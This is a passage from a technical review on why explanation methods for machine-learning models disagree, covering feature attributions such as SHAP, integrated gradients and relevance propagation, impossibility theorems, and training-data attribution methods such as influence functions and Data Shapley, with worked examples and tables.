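Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study in which 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues picked the pairs to cover various levels of disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

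When participants saw a disagreement, they could say which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0% of the cases where it was. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

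Judging explanations by intuition is risky, because one reason to explain a model is to find out whether it relies on something it shouldn't. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have missed the possible bias.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven of them resolved it with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve it. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

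### Relevance propagation alongside Shapley methods

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, applied both families to one ReLU network. They trained it on 2,000 simulated cases of

Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise,

so they knew roughly what each feature contributed. X2 has an average of 2. The basic rule therefore gives it a score of about 2 on average, and so do integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. When the baseline is the average of each feature, X2's scores shift down and centre on zero. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 differs in another way. It replaces the basic rule's negative scores with zero, so a case in which X1 lowered the output gives no sign of it.

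Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS and found the same low agreement on rankings. But when they compared scores for one feature at a time across defendants, the scores from most methods other than plain gradients correlated highly.

In the loan model, changing the baseline from zero to the average applicant lowers everyone's savings score by 1 and raises everyone's debt score by 11. Each feature's two sets of scores therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 across applicants, but the order of the features can change for an individual applicant. So the methods may agree on whose savings helped most and still give the same applicant different main reasons.

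Averaging over many cases can also hide disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT, a close relative of relevance propagation, with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over many baselines. Both were applied to a model that detects brief arousals in sleep recordings. Over the whole dataset, the two methods ranked the same three sensor channels highest, and their rankings of all the channels had a correlation of 0.93. But for a few channels that mattered a lot overall, the methods agreed much less about which moments of the recording were relevant.

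*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows that agreement falls quickly when a model is not linear. The study explains two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, and ranks the resulting scores by size. Both classifiers are trained on patterns that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, extracts from another model's activations.

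| Pair of methods | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | 1.000 | 0.617 |
| Integrated gradients and gradient × activation | 1.000 | 0.804 |
| SHAP and gradient × activation | 1.000 | 0.418 |

The first column comes from algebra rather than experiment. The last row is the closest to a result for relevance propagation, because gradient × activation equals its basic rule if the small network uses ReLUs.

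*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compares several relevance propagation rules with an approximation of Shapley values on networks used for error correction. The propagation rules gave less detail about which inputs mattered, and the Shapley approximation was preferred because it was easier to interpret. That is a reason to find it more useful, but a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful to the network.

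Agreement also tends to be low for text. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which covers models that summarise news articles, DeepLIFT and the model's attention weights had a pairwise rank agreement of 0.75. LIME and attention had 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random orders. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports particularly low correlations for a transformer. For two example texts, the average Kendall correlation (another rank correlation from −1 to 1) was 0.01 and 0.05.

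### Different questions about one model

Explanations can differ because the methods measure different things, because an estimate is noisy, or because the models being explained are different. The first reason accounts for much of the disagreement so far.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, study methods that work by removing features. They trace disagreement between such methods to two choices: how to credit interactions, and how to treat features that depend on each other. Their example is the model

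f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4,

where x1 has an average of 0, x2 and x3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x4 tends to follow x3.

When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, adding x1 before any other feature leaves the average output unchanged, because before x2 is known, it is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Adding x1 last raises the output by 3. A method can therefore give x1 a score of 0 or 3, while the Shapley value of x1 is 1.5. Methods disagree about x4 for a different reason, which is that marginal scores reflect only the term 2·x4, while conditional scores also give x4 some credit for helping to predict x3.

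GRANITE reduces such disagreement by splitting the data into regions and explaining each one separately. Among cases with x2 = 1, the first term is 3·x1, so x1 gets 3 whether it joins first or last. Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals. One round of splits left 26% of the disagreement between adding a feature first and adding it last, and three rounds left 3%. For the disagreement between marginal and conditional effects, one round left 37% and three rounds left 11%.

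The splits achieve this partly by changing which cases the input is compared with. In the example, x2 has a Shapley value of 1.5 over the whole dataset. Within the region where x2 is always 1, its score is 0 because x2 does not vary there. The regional explanation can still be useful, as long as the reader knows which cases it uses for comparison.

Sarpong and Commey cover a wider range of methods and distinguish them by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for conserving relevance between layers. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The loan example fits this view, since both columns are exact answers to reasonable questions.

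The settings of a single method can matter as much as the choice between methods. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) altered patches of satellite radar images to explain a network that marks floods in them. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five ways of filling them in. Different settings gave ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps of what mattered. The choice of filling needs particular care with radar images, because calm water looks dark, so a very dark patch can resemble a flood. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite work in climate science by Mamalakis and colleagues, which compared integrated gradients and SHAP under several baselines and recommends choosing the baseline to suit the scientific question.

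### Noise in the estimates

Two methods that make all the same choices should give the same scores, so any difference between them must come from errors in the calculation. Even small errors can change how features are ranked. If two features have true scores of 0.50 and 0.45, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, about 24% of runs put them in the wrong order.

Noise in Kernel SHAP can't explain the disagreement on COMPAS, because Krishna and colleagues ran the model on all 128 subsets of the seven features. They used 3,000 samples for German Credit and 500 for the news sentences, after checking that more samples made little difference to the scores. This check is useful but not conclusive, because scores that converge slowly also change little from one sample size to the next. Noise might be one reason Kernel SHAP agreed with the other methods less than LIME did on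 text.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured noise by explaining the same model repeatedly. The variance between Kernel SHAP runs was 0.007, about a twentieth of the variance between explanations of different models on the same cases. The study used tabular data, though, and noise is likely to be a bigger problem for images and long texts.

### Different models with the same prediction

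Thackshanaramana's main experiment uses only Shapley values and varies the model. It covers 24 datasets, four types of decision-tree ensemble, and logistic regression. The five types of model had average accuracies between 0.79 and 0.83. Thackshanaramana compared the explanations from every pair of models on the test cases where all five predicted the same label, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

The two models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8% of the pairs, though even sharing two of the three counts as differing. Only 8.0% of the pairs had no top-three feature in common. The rank correlation was below 0.5 for 35.4% of the pairs. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

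On census data about income, marital status, relationship and occupation consistently ranked highest in explanations of the tree model XGBoost. For logistic regression, the top features were education, sex and age, even though the people and the predictions were the same. A fairness audit based on the top three features would therefore flag sex only in the logistic regression model.

A smaller experiment included neural networks. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.552, compared with 0.827 for two linear models and 0.717 for two tree models. The average for two networks was only slightly higher than the 0.509 for a neural network and a tree model. Thackshanaramana suggests that networks reach different solutions depending on their random starting weights and the order of the training data.

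The study calls models "prediction-equivalent" if they give the same label, but one might give that label a probability of 51% and the other 99%, and there is no reason to expect two such outputs to be divided among the features in the same way. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the two programs can treat absent features differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap between the tree–tree and tree–linear averages was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for Shapley values in the main experiment. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but a difference between the two SHAP programs could also have contributed.

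In another experiment, XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, but they were probably identical, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. I would not rely on this result as evidence that models of the same type agree perfectly, particularly as pairs of different tree models averaged only 0.676.

Some disagreement between models is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking decides between every pair of features, not that scores add up. If two features are almost copies of each other, one accurate model may rely mainly on the first and another mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must then put a different feature first for each model, so it can't be stable, which would require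 the same ranking for both. A ranking can avoid this contradiction only by declaring a tie. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof.

An equally accurate model could have given a different ranking. This matters little to someone explaining one particular model, because the explanation should follow that model. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the ranking to learn about the world.

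### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, someone using the scores alone can't predict better than by guessing what the model would do if a feature changed slightly. The theorem applies to methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

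The theorem also has two conditions. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the small range in question, and the model class must be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition when the behaviours are piecewise linear.

Now take any two behaviours, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls", and any rule that uses the scores to decide between them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

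specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

An example with one feature shows why. Let V(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), with input x = 1 and baseline x = 0. V falls until x = 0.5 and then rises.

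| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Shapley value and integrated gradients | Basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 1 | 1 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 − V(x) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 0 in every row. A reader therefore can't tell from the score whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

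The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed or marginal baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to future work. The theorem doesn't cover relevance propagation, because its rules divide up the output, often with a share for the biases, instead of the difference between the output and a baseline output. In a network without biases, the basic rule matches integrated gradients from zero, but such a network can't satisfy the second condition, because its output at an input determines its output at every point between that input and zero.

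The basic rule distinguishes the three models in the table, but methods the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. The basic rule gives 0 to any feature whose value is 0, whatever the slope. The z⁺ rule never gives a negative score when the output is positive, so its scores can't show that raising a feature would lower the output.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and results might be better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tried to predict from each method's scores whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,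 but no method did well on images.

These tests concern small changes to one feature, which Shapley values don't measure, though people do interpret Shapley values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the criteria for admitting patients had no effect. A more direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a group of ten pixels in a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

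### Would agreement show that an explanation is correct?

Researchers have used agreement between explanations to test them, notably in a debate over whether attention weights explain a text model's answers. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain the answers, they should correlate with established attribution methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) compares LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP with one another and with attention, and concludes that rank correlation doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* adds that if the established methods don't correlate with each other, attention's failure to correlate with them is hardly evidence against it.

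High agreement can be just as uninformative. In the table of three models, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly, but the slope can't be read from either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. Under their theorem's conditions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has that behaviour and gets that score from every complete and linear method. All these methods therefore agree in the paper's central construction, although Sarpong and Commey cite the paper as showing that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable.

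Agreement between methods is better evidence when they could fail in different ways, but it still can't replace a direct test. In the study of sparse autoencoder features, SHAP's scores for the small neural network had a correlation of only 0.21 with the measured effects of changing the strength of the 116 features inside the model. SHAP's scores were much closer to those from integrated gradients.

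Agreement can also be trained into a network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the explanations of their model differ. This might make the model easier to explain. But since the methods agree on any linear model, training could raise agreement by making the network more nearly linear, and the added agreement would not show whether the explanations of the original network were right.

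Comparing explanations is more useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on a particular choice, such as the baseline. In the loan example, savings get +4 with one baseline and +3 with the other, so they helped the applicant relative to both. Debt gets −5 with the first baseline and +6 with the second, so anyone saying that debt hurt the application needs to add "compared with owing nothing".

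## Do methods that credit training examples agree, and can their answers be compared with feature scores?

Methods that credit training examples all rank the same items, so their agreement can be measured directly. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve of them on seven base language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, and ran the comparison on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

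Four of the methods use loss gradients, and one of these adds an approximate inverse Hessian, which makes it an influence function. Three compare the model's activations or attention patterns for different documents. Two use a separate embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, to compare documents. The last three, including BM25, compare the words in the documents.

Methods generally agreed better when they used the same kind of information. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. The methods grouped in much the same way across models and tasks, so the grouping doesn't seem specific to one set-up.

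### Three measures and an odd result

Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement in three ways:

- **Functional alignment** is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all the training documents, averaged over test examples.
- **Representational alignment** compares the lists of numbers from which the methods calculate their scores. It is high if the same pairs of documents have similar lists under both methods.
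- **Cross-method predictability** is the accuracy with which one method's scores predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. For each test example, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a one-parameter logistic regression to 1,600 pairs of documents and tested it on 400 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

Predictability was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between kinds, it exceeded 65% only for word-based and embedding methods.

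The influence function and the plain gradient methods had high representational alignment and predictability but negligible rank correlation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the inverse Hessian changes the scores but keeps the information about which of two documents matters more. They also suggest that one method can replace another even when their rank correlation is low.

This is hard to accept as stated, because a ranking consists entirely of pairwise comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the sign of the correlation varies between test examples. The regression has a separate weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative. Suppose there are two test examples. One method ranks three documents a, b, c for both, while another ranks them a, b, c for the first and c, b, a for the second. The correlations are 1 and −1, which average to 0, but the regression can still predict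 every pair correctly by using a negative weight for the second example.

More generally, the accuracy for a test example should be about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still near zero, the two methods probably agree on some test examples and give partly reversed rankings on others. Anyone using plain gradients as a less compute-intensive substitute for influence functions would need to know which applies to their test example.

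The result may also depend on how Schoenegger and Roth approximated the inverse Hessian. They used a quick closed-form formula rather than EK-FAC, and applied it only to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights.

They also read the top-ranked documents for some test examples. BM25 often picked documents that shared a prompt template. Methods based on gradients, activations or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, even though the two share neither a topic nor many words.

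### Higher agreement on BERT

Earlier results looked better for the substitutes that need less compute than influence functions. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) used BERT to classify film reviews and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Influence functions and plain gradient dot products gave highly correlated rankings of the training examples. Both correlated only modestly with rankings based on the similarity of the model's activations.

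They then removed the 500 training examples that each method ranked highest for a test example, retrained BERT, and measured the change in the probability of its original answer. These are averages over 50 test examples for each task:

| Method | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | −0.526 | −0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.516 | −0.446 |
| Similarity of activations (Euclidean distance) | −0.540 | −0.266 |
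| Random | −0.021 | −0.029 |

On film reviews, the three methods did about equally well, even though the third ranked the examples quite differently. This can happen when many training examples contain the same information, since removing either of two largely different sets of examples can then take away the same information.

The two gradient methods may agree partly because both tend to rank the same high-loss training examples at the top, whatever the test example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed this by using training sentences as test inputs. On film reviews, Euclidean distance between activations always ranked the sentence itself first, while influence functions and gradient dot products did so in about 0.01% of cases. Rescaling the gradients to the same length raised this to about 96%. The low figure isn't necessarily an error, because a sentence the model already fits well has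 almost no gradient. But two methods that mostly reflect the training loss will correlate even if neither explains much about the particular prediction.

Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, found an even sharper contrast on handwritten digits. To test how well a method finds similar examples, they checked whether its top-ranked training image belonged to the predicted class. To test its use for cleaning a dataset, they measured how early mislabelled images appeared in its ranking. Influence functions, calculated for the last layer only, scored 0.107 on the first test, where chance is 0.1, and 0.991 on the second, where chance is 0.5. A gradient similarity method scored 0.979 on the first test but only 0.030 on the second.

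### Data Shapley

Shapley's formula can also divide credit among training examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, called the result Data Shapley. The value function v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, so every set requires a new training run.

Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining score duplicate examples differently. Suppose a training set contains two copies of an example, and the model's accuracy is 90% with one or both copies and 50% with neither. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of 0, although removing both would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points. Shapley's formula gives 40 points to whichever copy is added first and 0 to the other, then averages over the two orders, so each copy gets 20.

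The earlier line through (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) predicts 3.5 at x = 3. Take the slope to be 0 when there are no data. The table shows how much each point contributes to the prediction according to three methods, with positive numbers for points that raise it:

| Point | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| (1, 2) | 2.52 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
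| (2, 2) | 0.27 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| Total, before rounding | 3.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

All three methods put the points in the same order, from most positive to most negative, so their rank correlations are 1. But they differ on whether (2, 2) raises the prediction. Adding that point raises the prediction if there are no other data and lowers it if the other two points are already there. Data Shapley averages over both situations, while the other two methods use only the second.

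Ghorbani and Zou estimate Data Shapley values by adding training examples in random orders and retraining after each one. They stop each run once performance is close to that of the full dataset, because the remaining examples add little. To test the values, they mislabelled some of the training data for three small models and inspected the examples from least to most valuable. Data Shapley found the mislabelled examples fastest for all three. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but were about as slow as random inspection for a spam filter and a small convolutional network.

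### In-Run Data Shapley

Retraining thousands of times is impossible for a large language model, and it would describe the average result of the training procedure rather than a particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by dividing credit separately at each training step. The value of a set S of training examples is the change in the loss on a validation example if only the examples in S had taken part in that step's update. By the additivity axiom, an example's Shapley values from all the steps can be added up.

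To first order, the examples in a batch have separate effects that add up, so there is nothing to average over. The Shapley value of example z at one step is

φ(z) = −η · ∇L(validation) · ∇L(z),

where η is the learning rate and a negative value means that z lowered the loss. This is the same as the idealised version of TracIn, which counts every step at which the example is used. The two must therefore agree perfectly, much as Shapley values and gradient × input do on a linear model with a baseline of zero.

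The second-order version adds a term for interactions within the batch. Suppose the validation example and two identical training examples each have loss ½(θ − 1)², with θ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. One copy alone would move θ to 0.1 and lower the validation loss by 0.095. Both together move θ to 0.2 and lower it by 0.18, so each copy gets a score of −0.09. The first-order formula gives each −0.1, for a total of −0.2, which slightly overstates the actual change of −0.18.

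In-Run Data Shapley can give very different credit to copies of the same example in different batches, because it measures their effects in one particular run, which depend on the order of the batches. With a learning rate of 1, the first copy would bring the loss to zero in one step, leaving the second with no gradient and no credit. Data Shapley with retraining would give both copies equal credit.

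Wang and colleagues use numbers that training already produces to compute all the required dot products during the ordinary backward pass, without forming a separate gradient for each example. For a simple layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their activations times the dot product of the gradients passed back from the layer above. When they trained GPT-2 on a collection of web pages, papers and other text, the first-order version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

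They also compared the method with influence functions. They rewrote a training document in several ways, used each version as the validation example, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 documents:

| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley (second order) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

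Both methods kept the original near the top even when the new text shared few of its words. However, one document's position is little evidence of whether the two methods rank the other documents similarly. Wang and colleagues conclude from the high ranks that a document can contribute significantly to text that doesn't resemble it, and that some data owners should be paid for such text. But they didn't check this by retraining the model without the document. In a separate test, they removed the roughly 16% of documents with negative values and retrained the model, which then reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

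The method requires the validation examples before training starts, so it cannot answer most questions about a finished model unless its developers saved checkpoints. Its shortcuts also assume plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that they do not extend directly to Adam. This matters because the choice of optimiser greatly affected the accuracy of the similar formulas that Deng and colleagues tested.

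### Lists with no items in common

A feature attribution for the concrete mix ranks cement, water and age, while a training data attribution ranks other concrete samples. No item appears in both lists, so a rank correlation between them is undefined. The totals also differ, since Shapley values for features add up to a difference in output and influence scores add up to zero.

For some simple models, one can divide the output both ways at once. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, do this for a linear regression by splitting each training example's contribution among its own features. Take three training points, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with targets 1, 2 and 2. The fitted model is x1 + x2, which predicts 14 at (10, 4):

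| Training point | Through x1 | Through x2 | Credit to the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Credit to the feature | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The bottom row contains the Shapley values of the features with a baseline of zero, and the last column contains the credit assigned to the training points. The two sets of scores summarize the same table in different ways, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar.

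The table's columns match the features' Shapley values only because no training point has both features. If some point had both, the columns would still add up to the prediction but generally wouldn't match those values. The table also doesn't use influence functions, which would give all three points a score of 0 because the model fits them perfectly.

### Do important words lead to influential examples?

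*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* describes two tests of whether the two kinds of explanation are consistent. Both tests used BERT, with words scored by gradient × input. The tasks were again film reviews and sentence pairs.

The first test compared training examples that had the predicted label and contained either the test text's highest-scoring word or one with a middling score. For film reviews, the examples with the highest-scoring word were more influential, but the trend was the opposite for sentence pairs.

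The second test deleted a word from the test text, recalculated the influence scores, and measured how much of the list of top examples stayed the same. If the explanations fit together, deleting the word that most supported the prediction should change the list most. The table shows the overlap for the top 0.1% of training examples:

| Deleted word | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
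| Strongest support for the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middling score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The film reviews fit the expectation. For sentence pairs, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list of influential examples most, and Han and colleagues conclude that the two explanations don't agree on this task. But deleting either that word or the one that counted most for the prediction changed the list far more than deleting a word with a middling score. Gradient × input therefore found words that affect which examples are influential, and only the expectation about their signs failed. The samples were small, with 50 reviews and 30 sentence pairs.

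### Scoring the pixels of a training image

Another approach is to score the features of the training examples themselves. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence of a training image with respect to its pixels:

−∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∂/∂x [∇L(z)],

where x is the image in training example z. The result estimates how editing each pixel before training would change the test loss. In the line example, the same calculation shows that moving the point (1, 2) slightly to the right lowers the prediction at x = 3 by 1/6 per unit. As Bacha and George point out, Koh and Liang used these derivatives to design harmful training images, not to explain predictions.

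Bacha and George explain predictions with training examples, but they use the cosine similarity of gradients instead of influence functions. In their experiments, the top examples from influence functions tended to be outliers. To make a heatmap of a training image, they differentiate the similarity score with respect to the image's pixels and average the result over noisy copies of the image. If a training photograph shows a person and a dog, the heatmap marks whichever of the two the test image shows.

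The heatmaps were tested by keeping only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, filling in the rest with the average colour, and training a small network on the result for one more step. Across 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for random pixels. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear when up to 60% of pixels were kept. Keeping the top 20% lowered the loss by only 0.078, half as much as keeping the top 10%. Since keeping more of the right pixels should help more, the masking itself probably affected the results. Training for one extra step is also a much weaker test than retraining.

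Their most useful example is a network trained to tell sheep from cows. They added a red square to the training images of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, a standard heatmap of the test image mostly marked the sheep and couldn't mark the red square, because the image didn't contain one. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and its heatmap marked the square.

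Shapley values could in principle also reveal the problem if the baseline image contained the square, because the square's absence from the test image would then get a score. But someone would have to suspect the square before choosing that baseline, whereas the training data attribution revealed it without anyone suspecting it first.

### Joining example scores with relevance propagation

DualView, later renamed DualXDA, combines scores for training examples with relevance propagation. It replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Most of the weights are zero, so most examples get no credit. The similarity between two inputs is the dot product of their activations in the last hidden layer, which is a sum with one term per neuron. Yolcu and colleagues use these terms as the neurons' starting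 relevances, then propagate them back to the pixels of either the test image or the training image.

For example, in the small network, the test input (2, 1) gives activations of 1 and 3, and a training input of (3, 1) gives 2 and 4. If the training example has a weight of 0.5, its score is 0.5 × (1·2 + 3·4) = 7, of which h1 contributes 1 and h2 contributes 6. The basic rule then assigns 6 to x1 and 1 to x2 in the test input, so x1 accounts for most of the match between the two inputs.

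In one example from Yolcu and colleagues, a network mistook a slanted 9 for a 3. The heatmaps matched three horizontal strokes in the training images of 3s with parts of the 9. This is a plausible explanation of the mistake, but the researchers tested only the example scores quantitatively, not the combined heatmaps.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies DualXDA to a vision transformer and reports that the heatmaps can't always show what each training image contributed. If the activations for several training images point in nearly the same direction, the starting relevances are nearly proportional, so the heatmaps look alike. Gradient × input also gives black pixels a score of zero, which made heatmaps of dark gorillas uninformative, so the study measured pixel values relative to the image's average colour instead of black.

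Concept Influence, from Kowal and colleagues, is another combination, but it links training examples to a direction in the model's activations rather than to parts of an input.

None of these studies runs Shapley values for features, relevance propagation and influence functions on the same network. Yolcu and colleagues come closest. They test influence functions, but they apply relevance propagation to DualView's scores rather than to influence scores. A planted flaw like the red square would allow a fair comparison of all three methods, because the researchers would know which part of the input matters and which training examples led the network to use it.
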